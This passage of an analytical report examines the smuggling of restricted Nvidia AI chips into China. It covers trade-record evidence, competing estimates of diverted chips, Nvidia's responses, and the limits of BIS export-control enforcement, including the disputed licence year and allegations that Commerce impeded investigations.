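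The deal still raised one of BIS's 2025 red flags, because Indosat had bought these racks with a Chinese user in mind. Aivres therefore had to consider whether INF's work could have a military use. INF told the Journal that it did no research with military applications and complied with US export controls. A seller could lawfully go ahead if it had checked this claim and had good reason to believe it.

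Thea Kendler, a Commerce Department official in the Biden administration, told the newspaper that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given the government a chance to examine buyers like Indosat. Without it, she said, the government was leaving companies to do their own checks. Nvidia replied that its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products. That evaluation could find a hidden Chinese owner or a false address, but here the Chinese customer was part of the plan from the start. Better screening would not have stopped the sale unless the government had asked Nvidia to refuse lawful business. Since November 2026, the same sale would need a licence, because of both its destination and the amount of computing power going to INF.

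Reporters could reconstruct the Indonesian deal from the people who had negotiated it, and the companies had little reason to deny a lawful contract. With Megaspeed, they could trace owners, add up imports and visit buildings, but they couldn't establish where a particular chip was by these methods. A visit covers only one building on one day, and a reporter outside a data centre can't read the serial numbers inside. The evidence from late 2025 suggests that Indosat's racks were in Indonesia then, but it can't show that they are all still there.

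## Trade records and estimates of how many chips are diverted

Reporters who looked into Megaspeed could visit only a few buildings. Customs and procurement records cover thousands of companies, but they seldom name restricted chips, which limits their use for measuring diversion. C4ADS, the non-profit that examined Megaspeed's ownership, found about $15 million worth of chips in these records. Estimates of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 imply a value of well over $10 billion. Researchers based those estimates on indictments and press reports, and had to guess how much smuggling had gone undetected.

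### Shipments and purchases in public records

For *Covert Compute*, a study published in September 2026, C4ADS searched Southeast Asian trade data, Chinese government records and company data. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

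The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments contained roughly 440 chips. The average shipment was worth $268,000, close to the $280,000 that Greg Lui allegedly paid per server in the California case. A typical shipment may therefore have been one server with eight chips.

The amounts in the trade data are small. The $13.4 million in shipments recorded over three years is about 0.5 per cent of the $2.5 billion in servers that prosecutors say one buyer ordered in the Supermicro case. It is only slightly more than the $12 million worth of servers that Malaysian customs officers seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026.

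The university purchases are better evidence that restricted chips are on sale in China than that smugglers brought them in recently. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a C4ADS fact sheet, describes a contract in which a state-owned telecoms institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. These could have been stock from before the controls. Shanghai Maritime University, which had not yet awarded its contract, wanted ten gaming cards and two A800s, and the A800s could also have entered China lawfully. The fact sheet's other two examples, networking equipment for a Peking University hospital and a facial recognition server, don't name an AI chip.

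An H100 in a Chinese contract is harder to explain innocently, because Nvidia launched that chip after the controls began. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) reports finding H100s as well as older models in more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. Costello, who works with the Chinese business data company WireScreen, traced 374 companies involved in the purchases. Many were intermediaries, which fits C4ADS's finding that regional resellers often handled the universities' orders.

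Earlier searches also found small quantities of chips. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), a study by open-source investigators, identified six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies. They were worth $642,060 in total, enough to buy about 21 chips at $30,000 each. One trail led to Suzhou Etron Technologies through a Vietnamese company also called Etron, which suggests that the smuggler was probably not trying hard to hide.

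### Why trade records find so little

Customs services classify goods by numerical codes for broad kinds of product. An AI server with eight H200s can have the same code as a server that runs a company's website. A sudden rise in server exports from Malaysia to Hong Kong might be worth investigating, but the code alone doesn't show whether any of the servers contained restricted chips.

Researchers can learn more where customs records include the exporter's own description of the goods. A search for "H100" will find a shipment described as "server with 8 H100 GPUs", but will miss the same shipment if the exporter accurately described it as "rack server". C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the amount diverted.

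Procurement records can also miss restricted chips. A university may buy equipment for a whole laboratory in one contract, with the chips as one item among dozens. C4ADS found many of the chips in such orders, but it could count them only if the buyer had listed them.

Such searches can't find shipments with false descriptions, which are common in the court cases. Chinese sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Trade records are therefore much more useful for catching exporters who didn't know the rules or didn't expect anyone to look than for catching large, careful smugglers.

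The records may also give a misleading picture of which countries chips pass through. C4ADS found shipments through India, which the November 2026 licence requirement doesn't cover. Its list of routes doesn't include Singapore or Thailand, though each appears in two of the six American prosecutions. This difference may reflect how smugglers work, or it may arise because researchers can get more detailed customs records from some countries than from others.

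*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, points out that prosecutors can also use payments and private messages, but only months or years after the shipments. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study by the think tank CSIS, concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, partly because smugglers combine several tactics. A shipment that goes through a shell company under a false description is much harder to trace than one that uses only one of these tactics.

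### Why Singapore's invoices don't show where chips went

In the year to January 2025, Nvidia recorded $23.68 billion of revenue from Singapore and $17.11 billion from China, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, a financial data page. Singapore has far too few data centres to use that many chips, so some commentators have concluded that many of them went to China.

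But these figures showed only where Nvidia sent its bills. In the quarter to July 2025, Singapore's share of billed revenue reached 22 per cent. *NVIDIA Q2 2026*, a summary of the company's earnings call, describes Singapore as an invoicing hub, mainly for American customers.

Nvidia has since switched to reporting revenue by where each customer is headquartered. When it restated its figures for the year to January 2025, it attributed $4.4 billion to all the countries it didn't list separately, including Singapore. At least $19 billion of the original Singapore figure must therefore have come from customers headquartered outside Singapore.

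The new figures can't reveal diversion either. Nvidia often sells to server makers such as Supermicro, which has its headquarters in California. The chips in the servers that Supermicro's co-founder allegedly helped send to China would therefore probably count as American revenue. The figures also won't show a Chinese owner that Nvidia doesn't know about.

Grunewald and Fist misread the billing data when they described the 18 per cent of revenue that Nvidia billed to Singapore as "exports to Singapore". They compared this figure with the small number of AI companies founded in Southeast Asia and suggested that a reasonable share of the chips had been going to China. The billing data don't support that conclusion. The mistake doesn't affect their estimate of total smuggling, because they didn't use the Singapore figure to calculate it.

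### Counting sellers in China

Estimates of total smuggling have risen quickly. CNAS (2023) estimated that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China a year if they tried. Grunewald and Fist, who also wrote that paper, gave a 50 per cent chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. In June 2025 they raised their median estimate for 2024 to about 140,000 chips, with a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

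The researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain number from a range they considered plausible, then calculates the spread of results. Their model has two routes into China. On the main one, many small sellers each get chips through shell companies. On the other, a few cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips as if for their own data centres and send some of them on.

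For the main route, Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of sellers by each seller's average sales. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising restricted chips in 2024, and they used a range of 38 to 150. They assumed that each seller sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. With middle values of 75 sellers and 130 chips a month, total sales would be about 117,000 chips a year, which is near their final median.

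Sales per seller is the weakest part of this calculation. Grunewald and Fist say the news reports they collected suggest an average of about 200 chips a year, the bottom of their range. If all 70 sellers sold that many, the total would be 14,000. They had good reason to include higher figures, because reporters also described single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a few large dealers can account for most of a market. But nobody knows how many such dealers there are, and their number could change the total tenfold.

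For the route through cloud companies, they assumed one to ten front companies, each ordering between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year and diverting at least 40 per cent of them. They saw only a 20 per cent chance that this route operated alongside the small sellers in 2024. The Supermicro indictment later described a buyer that worked much like this and was already ordering servers in 2024, so 20 per cent now looks too low.

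As a rough check on the estimate, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual cards. Among sellers who mentioned their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be about 98,000 chips. This gives the estimate only limited support, because several sellers may have been advertising the same servers and the researchers expected some listings to be fake.

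### Starting from known cases

*Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The study converts chips to H100-equivalents based on how many 8-bit operations they can perform each second, so an A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as about two and a half.

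Epoch AI wrote earlier, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, that smugglers had probably moved "tens of thousands" of Nvidia chips. Its new figure is much higher, mainly because two cases have since become public.

The group estimated the total twice, once from chips that disappeared outside China and once from chips on sale inside it. For the first estimate, it listed every public allegation from 2024 and 2025 and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total.

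Epoch AI allowed for uncertainty in the allegations. It assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers had reached China. For Megaspeed, it used Bloomberg's finding that the company had imported at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Anywhere from none to all of the other 50,000 might have gone to China. Epoch AI also reduced the total by about a fifth to allow for false or exaggerated reports.

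The paper then chose a median estimate of 25 per cent for the share of smuggling that these cases represent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

The estimated total depends heavily on what share of smuggling investigators and reporters are assumed to have found. In a rough calculation, using middle values for Supermicro and Megaspeed and the full amounts for the smaller cases, the known cases come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or about 150,000 after subtracting a fifth. If that is a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 600,000. The total would be about 190,000 if they have found 80 per cent, and 1.5 million if they have found 10 per cent.

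There is no good way to choose between these, because nobody has inspected a random sample of AI servers in Southeast Asia, the way tax authorities can audit random taxpayers to find out how much evasion they normally miss. The case against Lui shows that some smuggling had escaped notice, since his arrest, over sales allegedly made in 2023 and 2024, came months after Epoch AI's study. However, at $280,000 a server, his alleged $300 million in sales would add only about 8,600 chips to the 157,000 already on the list.

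Epoch AI may also have counted some chips twice. In April 2026 it treated Megaspeed and the unnamed buyer in the Supermicro case as different companies with different suppliers. In December, prosecutors alleged that the Supermicro defendants had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. If the missing Megaspeed chips were in those servers, counting them once would cut the total from about 600,000 to about 435,000.

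For its second estimate, Epoch AI used CNAS's method of multiplying the number of sellers by the sales of each, and got a median of about 700,000. It raised the limit on sales for April to July 2025, when the H20 ban gave Chinese companies more reason to buy smuggled chips. One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth during those months. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through dealers whom reporters might be able to find.

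The two methods give similar estimates, which is somewhat reassuring, but they aren't independent. Both count several of the same deals, including the orders for 2,400 and 4,800 chips that Grunewald and Fist used. Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of results, which produced a narrower range than either original, but averaging doesn't remove the error if both methods rely on the same exaggerated press report.

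### One indictment, 72,000 more chips

Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates a lower total of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, including 312,000 in 2025. For 2024, Zakaria used CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips and counted each one as an H100, although CNAS had assumed that some were weaker A100s.

The 2025 figure comes from a new simulation, which gave a median of 240,000 chips before the Supermicro charges became public. Zakaria then raised the lower limit on smuggling, and the median rose to 312,000, although the actual number of smuggled chips had not changed. Any estimate built from public cases will rise when prosecutors announce a large case, even if smuggling is falling.

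Zakaria's range for the 2024 and 2025 total, from 193,500 to 1,345,000, is also too wide. It is the sum of the two years' low estimates to the sum of their high estimates, which would be right only if both years were certain to be high together or low together.

A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates that China's AI companies need 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power. That is almost exactly the total Zakaria got by adding up smuggled chips, lawful imports, Chinese-made chips and computing power rented abroad. The agreement doesn't help measure smuggling, because smuggled chips make up only about a sixth of Zakaria's total. Without them, it would still be about 2.4 million, well within the range of error. The largest item is computing power that Chinese companies can use remotely, at about one million H100-equivalents.

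In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese distributors had sold at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in three months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). The newspaper had seen sales contracts and talked to people who knew about the deals. B200s were the most popular product. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents.

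This is some of the best evidence from inside China, but it is based on contracts rather than deliveries. A contract may fall through, and servers that pass from one dealer to another can appear in two contracts. *5G CATS*, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk all repeat the figure, so a reader could easily think that several groups had found $1 billion in smuggling when only one newspaper had.

The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's conversions where the original counted chips or dollars.

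| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90 per cent range | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 | Average sales per seller |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 | Share of smuggling that has come to light |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | 44,000 | None given | Each contract led to a separate delivery |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 | How far one indictment should raise the lower limit |
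| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million | Share of smuggling that has come to light |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS's figure for 2024 |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million | Share of smuggling that has come to light |

The ranges estimated by CNAS, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk all include 100,000 H100-equivalents for 2024, and both groups that cover 2025 think smuggling grew that year. But Epoch AI and ChinaTalk drew on CNAS's work, and all three relied on the same newspaper reports, so they could easily share the same errors. Their figures cover only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese subsidiaries bought for data centres abroad without the required licence.

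### Nvidia's answer

In May 2025, Jensen Huang told reporters that there was no evidence of diversion and argued that Nvidia's products were too big to smuggle. According to Fortune, he said a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, "so you're not going to be putting that in your pocket".

That is true of the largest systems, such as the racks in Indonesia. But most of the alleged smuggling involves ordinary servers with eight Nvidia chips each, and air freight companies move heavier machines every day. A large product is hard to hide from someone who opens the box, but the smugglers in several court cases allegedly relied on false labels and on nobody looking inside.

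Huang repeated the denial in November 2025. In June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged it in a letter to Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its audit committee, released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She cited the American prosecutions and press reports that Nvidia chips had reached the Chinese technology group Alibaba through a company in Thailand. She also cited a Bloomberg article about a Chinese AI firm that had disclosed servers with banned Nvidia chips worth $92 million, more than 50 times the value of the university purchases C4ADS found.

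Nvidia argues more convincingly that smuggled chips are of limited use. After the Financial Times report, it said that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition" both technically and economically, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a repost of the story. Nvidia doesn't support or repair such products. Zakaria agrees that it is unclear how much of the smuggled hardware works well in large clusters, though engineers outside Nvidia may be able to fix some of it. If many of the chips sit idle, the estimates may still be right about how many entered China, but they exaggerate how much smuggling has helped Chinese AI companies.

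The two sides may also disagree because one compares smuggling with Nvidia's revenue and the other with China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that about 280,000 chips reached China illegally in 2025. Its Supermicro figures imply a price of about $31,000 each, so the chips would have cost $8.7 billion, or around 4 per cent of Nvidia's revenue for the year. Losing all those sales would barely affect Nvidia. But Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power.

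Warren's letter also quotes a far higher figure from Culper Research, which alleges that China still accounted for more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in the year to January 2026. Culper is a short seller, so it profits if Nvidia's share price falls. Its figure includes sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries, some of which may have been lawful, so it isn't an estimate of smuggling.

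Huang has since acknowledged that some Nvidia chips ended up in China, so the dispute is now over how many. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published an estimate of its own. Warren had asked the company in June for the records behind its claim that there was no evidence of diversion, and had given it until the 18th to answer.

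## Why diversion is hard to detect and punish

Estimates of smuggling vary widely, partly because nobody has inspected enough AI servers to know how many are missing. BIS has few officers to inspect them, and smugglers can prepare for a visit. Even when officers find that chips are missing, prosecutors must still prove who knew about the diversion. Lawyers can also dispute whether BIS was enforcing the licence requirement at all for one year of sales.

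### Too few inspectors

In July 2026, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, asked Congress to raise the agency's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. In his prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), he said his staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". He wanted to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. In the Supermicro case, a single buyer ordered servers worth about 20 times what BIS had to spend on enforcing all its controls that year.

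Most of the new money would pay for 290 special agents, who build cases, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026). Visits to foreign buyers are mainly the job of export control officers. BIS had only 11 of them in 2025, according to an amendment to a House bill, Kamlager-Dove's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026). Kessler said in June 2025 that there were 12 and that he hoped to reach 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The increase to 25 may reflect new hiring, since Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 per cent for fiscal 2026, or Kessler may have been counting other staff too.

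BIS doesn't appear to publish how many of these officials work in Southeast Asia, or how many checks they make there. Kamlager-Dove gives a worldwide total of more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, an average of about 23 per country across all types of controlled products. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects, so even a large share of BIS's overseas staff could not visit them often.

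BIS has also lost experienced people. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites a Bloomberg report that staff turnover was nearly 20 per cent and that the number of licences processed fell by about 25 per cent. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies* (2025) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had not planned its long-term staffing needs since 2016. The November 2026 rule gives BIS thousands of potential new buyers to examine, although it also lets officials examine them before the chips arrive.

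### How an end-use check works

BIS visits foreign buyers to carry out what it calls end-use checks, some before it decides on a licence and others after the goods arrive. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026) describes how these checks work.

Analysts choose a transaction to check, using shipping records, licences and intelligence reports. They notify the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then visits the buyer, looks for the goods, collects evidence and recommends a rating. The rating is "favourable" if the buyer is using the goods as the rules require, "unfavourable" if there are signs of diversion or another violation, and "unverified" if the officer can't get in, can't find the company or can't establish what happened to the goods.

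If a check is rated unfavourable, BIS should put the companies on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead. If it is rated unverified, analysts should also nominate the companies for the Unverified List, a public warning that BIS could not complete its check.

The audit covers checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, not AI chips, but many of the problems it found would affect any product. Officers completed 676 of these checks and rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. They were unable to tell whether there was a violation more than twice as often as they found signs of one.

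Some of the weaknesses arose while analysts were choosing targets, before anyone travelled. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets. One analyst looked at the past 12 months of transactions, another went back five years, and a third didn't know about BIS's guidelines for choosing targets. Such a search easily misses servers with false descriptions, and export records don't include sales inside the United States.

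Advance notice also weakens inspections, because it may give a front company time to fill a warehouse with dummy servers, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did. BIS officers can't simply arrive unannounced in another country, because they depend on the host government. Singapore described the June 2025 check at Megaspeed as voluntary.

Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips would fill 17,000 servers at eight chips each. An inspector who spent two minutes on each server would need about 14 working weeks to check them all. Checking a random sample is more realistic. If 5 per cent of the servers were missing, a random sample of 50 would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The inspector, not the company, would have to choose the sample.

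The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that BIS analysts failed to open leads after some unfavourable checks, and that supervisors did not always make them take the required action. BIS had opened 290 cases about exports to Russia or Belarus and closed only seven. The auditors said a case generally takes four to five years, so most were probably still under way. BIS accepted four of the audit's six recommendations.

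In June, the Commerce Department's inspector general published a second report, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which covers China and Hong Kong. It found that officers carry out post-shipment checks on less than 1 per cent of the items exported there each year. BIS managers had not made sure that anyone had carried out the open checks the auditors reviewed, and BIS agreed to improve its monitoring. These checks cover exports with a declared buyer in China or Hong Kong, but a server smuggled through Malaysia has a declared buyer in Malaysia, so an officer in China wouldn't know where to look for it.

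### Finding the company at the top

Since 2023, the sale of AI chips has needed a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese, but a supplier may have to trace several layers of ownership to find out. Suppose a Malaysian data-centre firm belongs to a company in Singapore, which belongs to a third company in a country that keeps shareholders' names private. The supplier can check the Malaysian and Singaporean registers, but it can see only what the buyer chooses to disclose about the third company. The owner can easily add another layer, while investigating one can take a supplier weeks, and the supplier can't force anyone to hand over documents.

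Even accurate registers may be unhelpful. A local businessman can hold shares for somebody else, as Nvidia's critics suspect happened at Megaspeed. A Chinese group could instead lend a firm the money for its servers, choose its managers and rent all its computing power without owning any shares. Lawyers could dispute whether that makes the group a parent. If a Chinese citizen owns the firm personally, there may be no parent company in China.

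In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) proposed that the US give Malaysian officials advice and information to help them screen foreign investors and identify the real owners of new data-centre companies. Malaysia could demand records that a server maker in California can't. But it may not want to, since about half of its data-centre capacity reportedly serves the Chinese market.

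BIS's Entity List can help with companies that officials have already identified, but trade diplomacy limited its use. By July 2026, BIS had added no companies for eight months, according to the political news service Legis1. As part of an agreement with China, it had also suspended a rule that would have extended the list's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. The suspension was due to run until 9 November 2026. These limits may help explain why Megaspeed stayed off the list for 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. BIS filed the listing two weeks after the suspension was due to end, though by then the scandal at Nvidia had given officials another reason to act.

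### Proving what a supplier knew

Investigators may be able to trace a server found in Shenzhen to its maker within a day using the serial number, but showing that the maker did anything wrong is much harder. The maker may have sold the server to a distributor, which sold it to a reseller, which had a signed statement from a buyer that has since closed. The reseller's emails may be in Malaysia, and the person who arranged the last sale may be in China, where American agents can't arrest or question them.

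BIS can sometimes impose a civil penalty without proving that the seller knew of the violation. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors have to show that the seller broke the law wilfully, which usually takes messages or a cooperating witness. They had both in some of the cases against brokers and dealers. A company several sales away from the diversion may have no incriminating messages because it never discussed China with anyone.

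Employees are one of the few sources of information about what happened inside a supplier. In July 2026, a member of Congress questioned Kessler about the lack of whistleblower protections for people who report export violations, according to the Office of Rep. Julie Johnson's *Johnson in Committee* (2026). Singapore's fraud case began with an anonymous tip. A salesperson who suspects a large customer of diverting chips may keep quiet if they could lose their job for speaking up.

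The government also has limited time to bring a case. According to Sheppard Mullin, the limit is generally five years from the export violation, and David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, has supported extending it to ten. If investigators first hear about a sale two or three years after it happens, they have little time left to work through several countries' records.

Peters also thinks the fines are too low. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) told a House subcommittee that the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher. He suggested that penalties might start at four times the value, according to Lokmat Times. Suppose a reseller makes a 20 per cent profit on each sale. A fine of twice the value equals the profit from ten sales, so fines alone would deter the reseller only if BIS caught more than one sale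 in ten. With fines of four times the value, the threshold would fall to one in 20. Neither fine would do much to deter a shell company with no money, and for individuals the threat of prison probably matters more.

Kessler reports that the penalties BIS imposed rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. However, the three big settlements he described to Congress concerned chipmaking equipment, chip-design software, and a Bosch case involving microelectronics and automotive software. These settlements show that BIS can fine a large company for sending technology to the wrong buyer, but not that it can prove what a chipmaker or server maker knew about a distant reseller of AI chips.

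The administration has approved some Nvidia sales to China while prosecuting people for others, which can complicate a trial. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, said the government was "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*. Another former official suggested that prosecutors call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain the rules to the jury. That should settle the legal question, since a licence for one company doesn't allow another to smuggle, but jurors may still wonder how dangerous the chips can be if the president is willing to allow their sale.

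### The disputed year

From May 2025 to May 2026, suppliers had reason to be unsure whether they needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement from section 744.23 of the EAR to section 742.6, so it appeared only as part of a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce.

On Friday 29 May 2026, an anonymous paper about this began to circulate in Washington, warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". On Sunday 31 May, BIS published guidance stating that the requirement still applied. A spokesperson said the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023", according to a Reuters story in The Star.

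Officials spent the following week arguing in private over whether their own policy had created a gap, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Tech Times says the gap may have lasted nearly 18 months, but the guidance came only about a year after the promise not to enforce the rule.

BIS has a reasonable case. Its guidance says that BIS had stopped enforcing only the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and this requirement was older. The rule had also left the requirement for less powerful chips in its original place. If there had been a gap, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a licence for those chips but not for Nvidia's best ones, which nobody can have intended. On the day BIS announced it would not enforce the rule, it also told suppliers to be suspicious of a buyer that wouldn't disclose its ultimate parent.

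But exporters shouldn't have had to work this out for themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security could have addressed Chinese subsidiaries in a sentence of its May 2025 announcement, but it took a year to do so. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* also lists "the non-enforcement of" the Diffusion Rule among the agency's achievements. If a seller asked a lawyer at the time and got the wrong answer in good faith, prosecutors would find it very hard to prove that the seller broke the law wilfully.

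Nvidia said that a letter from the Commerce Department already bound it. If so, it had less reason to be confused, but its resellers may have had only the regulations to go by.

Nobody has published a count of the chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during the year. Reuters quoted one unnamed chip-industry source with "deep supply-chain knowledge", who put the number in the hundreds of thousands. At about $31,000 each, 200,000 chips would have cost $6.2 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a total of about 280,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2025, and most of the chips sold to subsidiaries would be in addition to those, because they stayed abroad. One person's guess isn't enough to conclude that subsidiaries bought so many chips, but it is a good reason to ask the server makers for their sales records, which should show who bought what, even if they don't show every buyer's real owner.

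The guidance also did little about chips already sold. BIS told "bona fide" data-centre operators that they need not stop using or servicing them "until further notice". According to Legis1, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga pressed Kessler about this at the July hearing, because it appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they should never have received. BIS may have wanted to avoid shutting down data centres over its own unclear announcement, but a subsidiary that bought early still did better than one that waited to ask.

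### Relying on companies that profit from the sale

BIS has few inspectors, so it relies on suppliers to find out who their customers are. A supplier knows the market much better than an official, but it earns money if it accepts a doubtful explanation and may lose a customer if it doesn't. The supplier may even be safer not asking, since a suspicious answer creates a legal duty to act.

Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 23 March 2026 that "self-blinding" doesn't protect a company and that Nvidia can't hand its legal duties to its partners. They also argued in the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, that if Nvidia could not detect customers in Southeast Asia who were diverting its chips, it was "extremely implausible" that it could control who used the chips it shipped directly to China.

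This last argument is weaker than it looks. Since January 2026, direct sales to China have come with conditions that most sales to Malaysia did not, such as independent testing in the US and caps on volume. BIS also knows the name and address of a licensed buyer in Beijing in advance. But it still depends on the buyer and seller to say who uses the chips afterwards, so the senators' doubts about relying on assurances also apply to direct sales.

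They also pointed to a rise of more than 3,000 per cent in Malaysia's imports of AI processors in a single year. That rise should have prompted questions, but Malaysia was building data centres rapidly, so lawful purchases would also have produced a large increase. The Supermicro indictment is much better evidence that the company's partners had missed something.

Banks and Warren asked Lutnick to determine whether Nvidia's public and private statements about diversion were "materially false or misleading" and had influenced licensing decisions. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that "strict compliance is a top priority", according to Nellis, and added that the administration's critics were unintentionally helping foreign competitors and that American industry should be able to compete for "vetted and approved" business. Nvidia may be right that losing lawful sales would help its rivals, but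 the reply doesn't address Jensen Huang's claim that there was no evidence of diversion.

A supplier also has reasons to be careful. It can lose licences over a scandal, and Nvidia had far more to lose from one in 2026 than from refusing a few neoclouds. That risk is a stronger deterrent for a company that expects to be in business for years and thinks officials will eventually find out than for a salesperson paid by the quarter. An earlier Senate inquiry recommended that outsiders periodically review advanced chip companies' export control plans, according to Newsday. Suppliers would still check their own customers, but the reviews would make it harder for them to overlook problems with a good one.

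### Claims that Commerce held cases back

In November 2026, former Commerce Department officials accused its leadership of failing to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported the more serious allegation that Lutnick and his deputies had impeded investigations ("Cases died inside Commerce," one source said) and that staff had turned to the FBI for help.

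*Lutnick Reportedly Blocked Nvidia Chip Smuggling Probes at Commerce* (2026), a Repocharts blog post summarizing the report, cites one source as saying that officials cut back "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips after meetings with Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. Lutnick's spokesperson called the claims "completely false".

The Megaspeed inquiry is the most detailed example. In 2025, a few weeks after Teter telephoned Kessler, investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), which draws on earlier press reports. They were separately told not to name Megaspeed to outsiders. The department has not said who gave the first instruction, and YAC News notes that the timing doesn't prove the call caused it.

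When Teter later emailed the agents, they declined to meet him and forwarded the messages to Kessler, who told them to follow the rules in handling the case. Some officials still worried that the contact could taint the case, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of a New York Times report. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work and took over.

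These facts are consistent with either interference or caution. A senior official might want to control contact with Nvidia to protect the company, or to stop its lawyers from approaching individual agents. Moving a case to the Justice Department seems an ineffective way to suppress it, since prosecutors there can bring criminal charges and Commerce can't. In December, those prosecutors named Megaspeed in an indictment.

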